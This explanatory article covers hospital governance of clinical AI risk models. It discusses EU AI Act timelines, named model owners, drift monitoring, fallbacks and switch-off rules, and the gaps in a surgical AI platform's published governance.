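AI that needs an independent assessment as a medical device also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data and design for human oversight. Hospitals that use these systems must monitor them, keep logs and assign trained people to oversee them. They must also suspend use if they suspect a danger to patients.

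These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In the meantime, device law still requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

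### The least a hospital should have in place

Much of the oversight has to be local, because no regulator will notice that one hospital's laboratory has renamed its creatinine test. Each model needs a named owner with the time and authority to act. The owner should understand the surgical decisions involved and have technical staff on call for data problems. Even if a vendor supplies the software, the hospital needs its own owner, because the vendor may not see local changes in coding or care.

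The model's owner needs several kinds of monitoring because each detects different failures. Daily checks on missing inputs and the number of scores would reveal a broken data feed. Monthly or quarterly checks on calibration, both across the hospital and within patient groups, would reveal drift. The hospital also has to record who saw each score and what they did. Otherwise, when predicted complications don't occur, it can't tell whether the model has drifted or clinicians prevented them by acting on the warnings.

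Staff need a fallback for when the score is missing or wrong. For a preoperative model, this could be the anaesthetist's own assessment and the ASA class. A ward that has reduced routine checks because of low scores would need enough nurses to restore those checks at once. Hospitals can quickly come to depend on these systems. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions of the sepsis model silently because the hospitals relied on them for patient care.

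The hospital should decide in advance what would make it switch the model off, and who can do so at night. ACP Internist reported that one hospital temporarily disabled its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19, after the pattern of alerts changed. *High Time for Pathology AI*, written for laboratories, offers a more formal approach that would also suit surgery, with warning and stop thresholds, temporary suspension when safety is threatened, and a plan for returning to an earlier version. It treats retraining as an option after someone has found the cause of a problem, not as an automatic response.

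Published plans for surgery are less specific. *Artificial Intelligence for Dynamic Risk Assessment and Outcome Optimization (AIRO)* (Gainer, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician-led platform for heart surgery that is meant to update risk estimates in near real time once a hospital connects it to its records. Its governance structures cover data security, auditability and oversight of the models. An audit trail would help an owner investigate a bad score and identify patients whose care the software had influenced. But the paper's abstract does not mention a fallback or a rule for switching a model off. The platform's effects on clinical practice and patients are also untested, so its governance has not been tried in a live failure.
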